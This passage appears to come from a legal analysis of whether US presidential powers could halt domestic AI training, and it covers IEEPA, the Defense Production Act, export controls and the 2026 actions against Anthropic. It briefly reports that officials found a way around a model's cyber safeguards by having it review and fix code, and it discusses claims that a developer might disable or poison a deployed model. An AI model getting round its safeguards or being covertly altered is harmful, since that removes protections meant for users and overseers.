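IEEPA is a poor fit for a domestic halt because the threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and the law reaches only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

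Courts have applied the second limit loosely. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity, reasoning that foreigners had an interest in money destined for them. A laboratory that rented chips in New Jersey from Nebius, a Dutch company, would be using foreign-owned property, so the act could plainly cover it. A laboratory that owned its chips would be harder to reach. The government might point to a foreign shareholder, but owning shares in a company does not normally give the shareholder an interest in each of its machines. Laboratories could also rearrange their leases and loans to escape the order.

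The foreign-threat requirement is probably the bigger obstacle. If the danger is that an American company will lose control of its own model, the threat originates in the United States. A president could instead cite a foreign threat, such as China stealing the weights, but would then have to explain why he was stopping all training rather than requiring better security.

Government lawyers would also have to contend with the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. President Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Six justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs. The act lists nine things a president may do, and taxing is not one of them. The majority could find no other statute in which the power to "regulate" includes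 the power to tax.

That part of the ruling does little to weaken the legal case for a halt. IEEPA lists prohibitions, though not tariffs, among the president's powers, and the Supreme Court gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the act allows. The majority also declined to say how far the president's power to regulate imports extends.

In a part of his opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined, Roberts also rejected the tariffs under the major questions doctrine and saw no exception for emergency laws. The three also saw it as evidence against the tariffs that no president had claimed a tariff power under IEEPA in half a century. No president appears to have claimed a power under it to shut down domestic research either. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was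 enough to decide the case. Under that approach, a halt would still face the two foreign limits.

A president could use IEEPA more effectively against the supply of chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips used for AI, and a Taiwanese manufacturer has an obvious property interest in chips it has not yet delivered. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 also lets a president restrict imports if the Commerce Department investigates and finds that they threaten national security. Either measure would slow the construction of new data centers but would not stop a training run on chips already installed.

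IEEPA has one more exclusion, the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, with exceptions for espionage and some export-controlled items. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exclusion to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because users were sending each other videos and other information across borders.

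It is unclear whether model weights are informational materials. A company could argue that they are numbers recording patterns in text and that the amendment covers every format. The government could answer that weights work more like a machine than a book. It could also cite Treasury regulations that apply the amendment only to material that already exists in full, which would leave out a model still in training. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept Treasury's reading.

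The dispute might not arise over a purely domestic training run, because the run neither imports nor exports information. It would arise if the government cited a transfer of data or weights across the border as the foreign connection. The government would do better to rely on foreign-owned chips, which are not information.

Presidents have already used IEEPA on AI when the target was foreign. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Ban Act uses nearly the same threshold, but the Treasury rule does not restrict training by anyone in the United States.

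### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the war in Korea. Unlike IEEPA, it applies directly to American companies and requires no foreign connection. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president can therefore no longer use the act to seize a laboratory's chips or model weights.

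The strongest remaining powers are in Title I of the Defense Production Act. The simplest is the priority order, which moves the government's purchases to the front of a company's queue. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this power well established and notes that the government regularly uses it for software and other defense purchases.

In theory, the Pentagon could order so much computing that cloud companies had none left for large training runs. It would have to pay for all of it, which at $2 an hour per chip comes to about $1.75 billion a year for 100,000 chips. The government would also have to show that the orders promoted national defense, and orders placed only to keep others from using the computing would be easy to challenge in court.

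The allocation power comes closer to authorizing a halt. It lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent he thinks necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. A president might declare advanced chips scarce and allocate them on the condition that nobody use them for a training run above 10^25 operations.

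The words "upon such conditions" could cover such an order, and Title I is explicitly about directing the economy, which would help with the major questions doctrine. But the statute is meant to secure supplies the country needs. To control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A halt would instead leave chips unused so that they do not produce something dangerous. If the military had all the computing it wanted, the president would struggle to make the required finding honestly.

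The allocation power also has little history to support an ambitious use. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, has documented that presidents have barely used it since the Korean War. Baker thought its broad wording was the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". A court applying the major questions doctrine might count that against an ambitious use of the power.

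So far, the administration has threatened to use Title I to expand its access to an AI company's technology. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act unless Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplied its technology without certain restrictions on military use. The penalty for violating Title I is up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, much less than the 20 years in prison under the Ban Act.

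The act's Title VII lets the government demand information. President Joe Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, to require AI companies to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, the results of safety tests, and who held the model weights and how they were protected. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect such reports every quarter, but never made it final. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president could use Title VII to find out whom a halt would affect, but not to impose one, because a company can comply with a reporting duty and keep training.

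Title VII might also help companies that wanted to stop. Competitors who agree to produce less can violate antitrust law, but section 708 of the act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they join a government-approved voluntary agreement to help provide for national defense. Officials used this power during the pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries. Using it for a joint pause by the largest laboratories would be new, and critics could object that Congress meant the power to increase production. But because the agreement would be voluntary, no laboratory would be forced to pause and have reason to sue.

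The voluntary-agreement power is one of the few parts of the act that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the others lapsed in October 2025. Congress restored them in November and in December extended them to September 30, 2026. During the lapse, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thought they could arguably still place orders under existing ones.

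The government's defense production powers did not lapse again in September 2026, because Trump signed a stopgap spending law early that month that extended them (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). The Senate's draft set the new expiration date at December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). On October 22, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act's financing powers for oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). At the start of December, a president planning a halt under Title I had less than two weeks before he would need Congress to renew the power.

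Congress might also narrow the Defense Production Act. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to 2031. The bill would allow Title I orders only to address a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This would do little to restrain a determined president, who can declare a national emergency himself.

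### Export controls inside the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export certain goods, software and technology. It can do this through a published rule or through an is-informed letter, which privately notifies a company that a particular export now needs a license. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Ban Act.

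The law can treat sharing technology within the United States as an export. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, that counts as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. It can happen in a conversation, in a document or on a screen, as long as the colleague learns the controlled information. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people with refugee status or asylum.

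Export controls on sharing technology with foreign nationals would give a president considerable influence over AI laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers. If the Commerce Department put the methods for training models above 10^25 operations on its control list and refused every license, a laboratory would have to keep its foreign staff away from that work, possibly including the people who designed the model and knew how to repair a failing run. Some runs would stop, but a laboratory with enough citizens and permanent residents could continue, so the order's effect would depend on a laboratory's staff rather than on how dangerous its model was.

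Companies could also escape many of the export rules by releasing their methods or even their model weights to the public, because the rules generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain without restriction. Export controls meant to keep dangerous models from spreading would therefore give developers a reason to publish them.

The Biden administration came closest to applying export controls to the models themselves. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licenses to export unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Trump administration has since relied on export-control law in a June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

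Companies have fewer ways to challenge export controls than most regulations, because Congress exempted the controls from much of the ordinary law on agency rulemaking and judicial review. A company could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute. A total ban on domestic training would invite the second argument, because the act covers exports and certain activities connected with weapons and foreign military or intelligence services, but does not give the department general control over what Americans build and keep in the country.

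### Closing the wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called an internet kill switch. If the president proclaims that there is a war or a threat of war involving the United States, he can close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed. Congress added that power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The president also has a separate power over radio stations, which he can use in a wider range of emergencies.

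A president could use section 706 to cut a data center's outside connections if he could justify proclaiming a threat of war. Users would lose access to any models running there. A training run spread over several sites would also stop, because the sites could no longer exchange results. A run inside one building could continue if the training data were already stored there.

To stop that run, the government would have to argue that the data center was a facility for wire communication. The definition does include equipment "incidental" to sending signals by wire, and the chips in a cluster send one another signals over cables. But the purpose of that traffic is computation, and the government's reading would make almost any office with a computer network a communications facility. A court would very likely reject that reading, and the major questions doctrine would give it another reason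 to do so.

### Would national security change the outcome?

Defenders of a presidential halt would say that judges should be less suspicious of a security order than of a rule about evictions or power plants. Congress writes broad security laws because it cannot predict the next threat, and the president has intelligence that judges lack. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued on similar grounds that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He dissented in *Learning Resources*, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, and would have upheld the tariffs.

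The Court has given presidents great latitude in this area before. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it upheld orders that carried out the agreement freeing American hostages in Iran. The orders canceled court-ordered freezes on Iranian assets and suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran. IEEPA clearly authorized canceling the freezes. No statute specifically authorized suspending the lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension largely because Congress had long accepted presidents' settlements of Americans' claims against foreign governments.

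Opponents of the halt would respond by citing *Youngstown*. Truman also claimed to be protecting national security, during a war, and he lost because he was giving orders to private industry at home. When Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws, he quoted Jackson's warning from that case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, but only for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to impose them to Congress alone. He did not decide whether that exception could apply to powers the president shares with Congress.

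That reservation would help a president who restricted chip exports or foreigners' access to weights, but it would do little for a domestic halt, because the power to regulate commerce between the states also belongs to Congress. Only two other justices joined Roberts's discussion of the doctrine, so nobody can be sure how the full Court would treat a security order about AI. But a president who stopped training by companies with no relevant foreign connection would have trouble fitting the order within even Kavanaugh's exception.

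### What the current administration has ordered

The Trump administration's main order on the most advanced models, Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, relies on cooperation. It directs officials to set up a classified process for deciding which models have cyber abilities serious enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

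*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, rules out treating its section on frontier models as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is weaker than the ban on mandatory government clearance of new models that the law firm Linklaters describes. The order leaves intact any power that agencies have under other laws, so an official with valid authority under export-control law could still use that authority. Trump or a later president could revoke the order at any time, as Linklaters points out, but revoking it would not create a power to halt training.

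| Authority | Could it stop a domestic training run? | Main legal weakness | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Constitution alone | Only the government's own runs | *Youngstown*: regulating private industry is for Congress | None to halt private training |
| IEEPA | If foreigners have an interest in the chips or other property, and the threat is foreign | Little help against an American company using its own chips | Limits on investment in Chinese AI companies |
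| Defense Production Act, Title I | Possibly, through conditions on the allocation of chips | Congress meant it to secure supplies; expires December 11, 2026, unless renewed | Threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | No, but it can require reports and protect a voluntary pause | No power to prohibit training | Biden's 2023 reporting requirement, rescinded in 2025 |
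| Export Control Reform Act | Indirectly, by keeping foreign staff away from the work | No general power over work that Americans do at home | 2025 rule on weights, abandoned; June 2026 directive to Anthropic |
| Section 706 | By cutting connections between sites; probably not inside one building | Needs a war or threat of war; covers communication, not computing | None known |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Creates no new power over companies | Voluntary government access before release |

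## Two federal actions against Anthropic in 2026

Neither of the federal government's two main actions against Anthropic in 2026 stopped the company from training models. In June the Commerce Department made it withdraw its two newest models from use for more than two weeks. Since March the Pentagon has been trying to remove the company from its supply chain. Only the Pentagon dispute produced court rulings. A trial judge in California and an appeals court in Washington reached opposite results a month apart, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws with different wording.

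### The Fable and Mythos directive

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter was an export-control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By the end of the evening, the company was turning both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

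The company did not explain why it could not keep serving Americans. By its own count, it had deployed the withdrawn product to hundreds of millions of people, and it presumably had no way to check their citizenship in one evening. An IP address shows a user's approximate location but not their citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers to consider whether they now needed controls for establishing users' nationality.

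*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic had built Fable 5 on Mythos 5 and added safeguards to keep users from accessing the underlying model's cyber abilities. Officials had apparently learned of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

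That is one side's account, and the government had not published the directive, its reasons or its legal basis when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared later in June. Because reports named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the sender, Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act, particularly the power to send a private “is-informed” letter.

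Such letters are usually narrow. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell two of its most advanced chips to China and Russia. The directive to Anthropic covered everyone who was not American, for products that had needed no license the day before. It also seems to have gone further than the usual deemed-export rule, since Anthropic's summary mentions no exception for permanent residents.

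No court has tested the department's theory, which had weak points. Just Security describes the power to send these letters as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, but the danger Anthropic described was a model that found flaws in software. The department might have relied instead on its power over support for foreign militaries and intelligence services, but most of Fable's foreign users presumably had no connection to either.

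It was also unclear whether using Fable from abroad counted as an export. Customers received answers from Anthropic's servers but never received Fable's weights. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that selling foreigners computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. Members of Congress have proposed bills to change that.

The government would have had a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers, at least those with access to the weights or the methods behind them. That part of the directive also came closest to halting AI development, because it kept some of the company's researchers away from its best model.

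### Eighteen days without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the directive on June 23. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return on July 1. The suit then ended without a ruling on whether the directive was lawful.

A federal court loses its power to decide a case once it is moot, meaning that nothing remains in dispute. But the government cannot always escape review by withdrawing an order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials took an American citizen off the No Fly List while he was suing over it, then argued that the case was over. The Supreme Court unanimously let him continue because the government had not shown that it would never put him back on the list for the same reasons. A company whose service was briefly halted could make the same argument, though many would have little reason to keep paying lawyers once their service was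 back.

The directive lasted 18 days. In the Pentagon dispute, the California judge moved quickly but still took 17 days after Anthropic sued to grant a preliminary injunction. A president could therefore stop an AI company briefly on a weak legal theory, then withdraw the order before a court ruled on it. But an indefinite halt would give companies the time and motive to see a lawsuit through.

### The supply-chain designations

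The Pentagon dispute began over a contract. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

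At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

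On March 3 Hegseth followed up with two formal designations, each under a different statute. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to a wider range of government technology purchases. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

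Anthropic had mixed success at first. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the orders challenged in her court. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court's decision still came 200 days after Anthropic filed.

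On August 27, Lin issued the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

| Question | Judge Lin, August 27 (Section 3252) | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
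| Who must pose the risk? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What might they do to the system? | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
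| Did Anthropic deserve a chance to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In the California case, Lin also ruled on a matter that was not at issue in Washington, Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. This order most resembled a halt, since it restricted what private companies could do with one another. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it and did not try to defend it.

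Anthropic argued, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to give the agencies his instruction. Lin rejected that claim because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, but on other grounds she blocked agencies from carrying out the instruction.

### "Adversary" and "manipulate"

The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

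Lin found that this did not match the 2010 law, which she read as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code. She reasoned that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The law's history supported her reading, because Congress had been worried about counterfeit parts and tampering by suppliers.

The evidence on the technology also favored Anthropic. The company showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that many other technology suppliers could in theory hide something harmful in an update.

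In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied a different statute, which does not contain the word "adversary". The National Law Review reports that the majority relied on the phrase "otherwise manipulate". In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons for doing so. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under her statute, but held that the statute before him did not require one.

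Katsas also considered the restrictions a practical danger. He noted in the opinion, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that they had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked of it. He wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" as expected. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, had criticized Lin on similar grounds. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

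Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" in isolation. Courts often limit a general phrase at the end of a list of specific acts to acts of the same kind. The neighboring words here were "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation. Otherwise, she warned, a contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

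Her concern has some merit because ordinary products fit the majority's definition. The National Law Review's examples include a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying and a developer that can send updates. Training also deliberately changes how a model behaves, so it is hard to see which AI developer would fall outside the majority's reading.

If judges read the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" as Katsas read "manipulate", a company facing suspension could not defend itself by showing that it meant well and had taken care. Congress could make the result more predictable by stating in any halt law whether intent matters. The Ban Act's pause avoids this argument because it depends on a count of operations.

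### Punishment for speech

Anthropic also claimed that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety. To prove retaliation, a company must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority agreed on the first two points but disagreed on whether Anthropic's speech caused the government's action.

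Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The punishment came one day after the company's public refusal. On March 4, two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found it hard to believe that he would say this to a company he thought might sabotage American weapons.

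Katsas put more weight on the preceding two years. In the passage of his opinion that Reason published, he observed that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long article in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Katsas dismissed the insults in Hegseth's post as a poor basis for judging whether an official action is lawful.

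Each reading explains part of the timeline. Katsas persuasively counters the idea that officials simply disliked Anthropic's opinions, since they had tolerated them for years. He explains less convincingly why a failed negotiation should end in a public denunciation when the department could have dropped the contract. Henderson did not reach the free-speech claim because she would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute.

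The two judges were also examining different measures. Katsas was reviewing an exclusion from one department's supply chain, and wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous. Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. Courts usually give the government more freedom when it responds to the speech of its employees and contractors than when it regulates the public. Lin held that the government could not claim that extra freedom because the orders went far beyond ending a contract, and that the government would have lost even if it could.

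A national halt would clearly be regulation of the public, so the government's victory in Washington offers limited help in defending one. But a retaliation claim would be hard to make against a halt that applied to every company above a threshold, whatever its executives had said. The claim would be much more useful against an official who suspended one developer, particularly one that had just criticized the administration. At the hearing in California, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

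### When the company gets to respond

The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic before acting. Lin held that the designation had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work, and that these two harms together entitled it to notice and a chance to respond. She saw no sign of an emergency that would justify skipping this step. She also thought a response would have been useful, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company controlled installed models.

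The D.C. Circuit majority held that the government had a legitimate need to act quickly and that a chance to object afterward was enough. The Pentagon answered Anthropic's objection on June 3, three months after imposing the designation, by reaffirming it (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Anthropic then filed a second petition to make sure its challenge covered the new decision.

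The majority's position is hard to reconcile with a ruling from the same court five weeks earlier. On August 18, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a Chinese technology company, the unclassified evidence against it before labeling it a "Chinese military company." Lin relied on that decision and saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic's designation differently. The majority evidently thought the need for speed was greater in Anthropic's case.

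Hesai's victory was only partial because, as Lin noted, the court found procedural errors and sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the label in place in the meantime. An AI company that challenged a suspension on procedural grounds could likewise win its case and still have to leave its chips idle. Lin canceled Anthropic's designation outright because she had also found that the statute did not allow it.

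### The petition for rehearing

The rulings gave Anthropic a partial victory. Lin's decision removed the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the designation under the 2018 law still lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The National Law Review suggests that some contractors may give up Claude entirely because it is often unclear whether an office tool counts as part of a military contract. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

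On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches practically every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company also accused the majority of departing from the court's own due-process decisions and excusing procedural failures as harmless.

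The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with the Hesai decision give Anthropic a better chance than most petitioners. If the full court adopted her reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon would lose its one remaining designation.

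## Whether training a model is protected speech

Anthropic's retaliation claim concerned its executives' public statements. A company fighting a national halt would go further and argue that training a model is itself speech. A judge would first decide whether the First Amendment applies to training at all, a question lawyers call coverage. The halt only has to pass rational-basis review if the First Amendment doesn't apply. Otherwise, the government must meet a stricter test, though it may still win.

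A halt might affect four parts of a laboratory's work: the code engineers write, the weeks of computation that run it on chips, the weights this computation produces, and the outputs the model generates when someone uses it. Courts would probably treat these parts differently. The Ban Act's pause would stop the computation for covered systems and the release of new ones, so new weights and outputs would never reach the public. It does not appear to stop anyone from writing or publishing training code, which has the best claim of the four to be speech.

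### The code that engineers write

In the 1990s, the government treated encryption software much like a weapon and required a license to export it, which included posting it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. Source code is the text programmers write and read. Other software translates it into object code, which is meant only for machines to read.

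A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The panel had evidence that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work, and the majority held that code used in this way was expressive. The dissenting judge called source code a building tool. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the dispute became moot before the rehearing. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein*, although it is not binding precedent.

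Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs that showed how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit treated all source code as speech, whether or not a program had been used to communicate anything. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court said that what the code could do mattered only when examining the government's reasons for restricting it. It called for intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

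*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports arguments on both sides. Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, in both source and object code. The Second Circuit, in New York, held that either kind of code could be speech when one programmer shares it with another. But it upheld the law against distributing the program, because Congress was concerned with what the program did to DVDs. The court also said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, which could apply to starting a training run, since that involves commanding many computers.

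Based on these precedents, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms used to train and run models. Engineers write these algorithms in Python, discuss them with one another, and often learned them in graduate courses. But Bernstein was an academic, and Mark and Scher caution that a court might treat a company's proprietary algorithms differently.

Since then, an appeals court has become more skeptical that code is speech. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give files for 3D-printing guns to residents who weren't licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued along with the Second Amendment Foundation. The Third Circuit ruled against them on February 12, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, held that the First Amendment does not cover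 "purely functional code".

Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive, while code can perform a task that expresses nothing. She used law professor Orin Kerr's reply that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank. She argued that judges should instead look at the facts of each case and ask whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

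The court never decided whether files for printing guns are speech, because the complaint listed file types without explaining what each file did or who its audience was. The company had turned down a chance to add those details, but an AI company suing in the Third Circuit would know to include them. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggested that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances, since the court accepted that the First Amendment covers some code.

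In August, Defense Distributed's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argued that the Third Circuit had departed from *Junger* by treating the usefulness of code as a reason to withhold First Amendment coverage. They also noted that, two weeks after Krause's ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted her questions and refused to block a restriction because the complaint did not address them.

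A challenge to the Ban Act would more likely begin in California or Washington, D.C., where the question is open. Courts in California have only the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion as guidance. The D.C. Circuit remarked in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022) that writing and sharing code counts as speech, but the government had already conceded the point.

### The weights

A company's best argument for protecting its weights as speech is that they are information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing but let researchers and others have them. The majority opinion described creating and sharing information as speech. A training run creates information, and a developer that publishes its weights shares it. *Corley* also supports the argument,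 because the court there treated even code that programmers can read only with difficulty as speech.

Krause read *Sorrell* more narrowly. The Supreme Court had not decided that the prescription records were speech, and she thought it struck down the law because Vermont was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. She found a closer comparison in aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they are full of information. Pilots rely on a chart much as they rely on a compass, without considering what its maker had to say.

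Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. They reason that nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one, and that even specialists understand little of what goes on inside a model. They also argue that weights give instructions to a machine, much like the object code that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. But the *Bernstein* majority expressed no opinion on object code, because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses, so the case helps the government less than this comparison suggests.

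The other reasons are stronger, especially against a company that keeps its best weights secret. Such a company would have trouble showing that a file communicates something when almost nobody is allowed to see it. Meta would be a better plaintiff than OpenAI on this point, because outside researchers download the weights of Llama 3.1 to study and alter them. This resembles the evidence of actual use that persuaded the majority in *Bernstein*.

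### The outputs

The first federal judge to consider at length whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes was not convinced that it does, even though chatbot output is the clearest case for applying the amendment to AI. A Florida mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She blamed his conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss her claims and, according to Akin Gump's account of the ruling, compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected speech.

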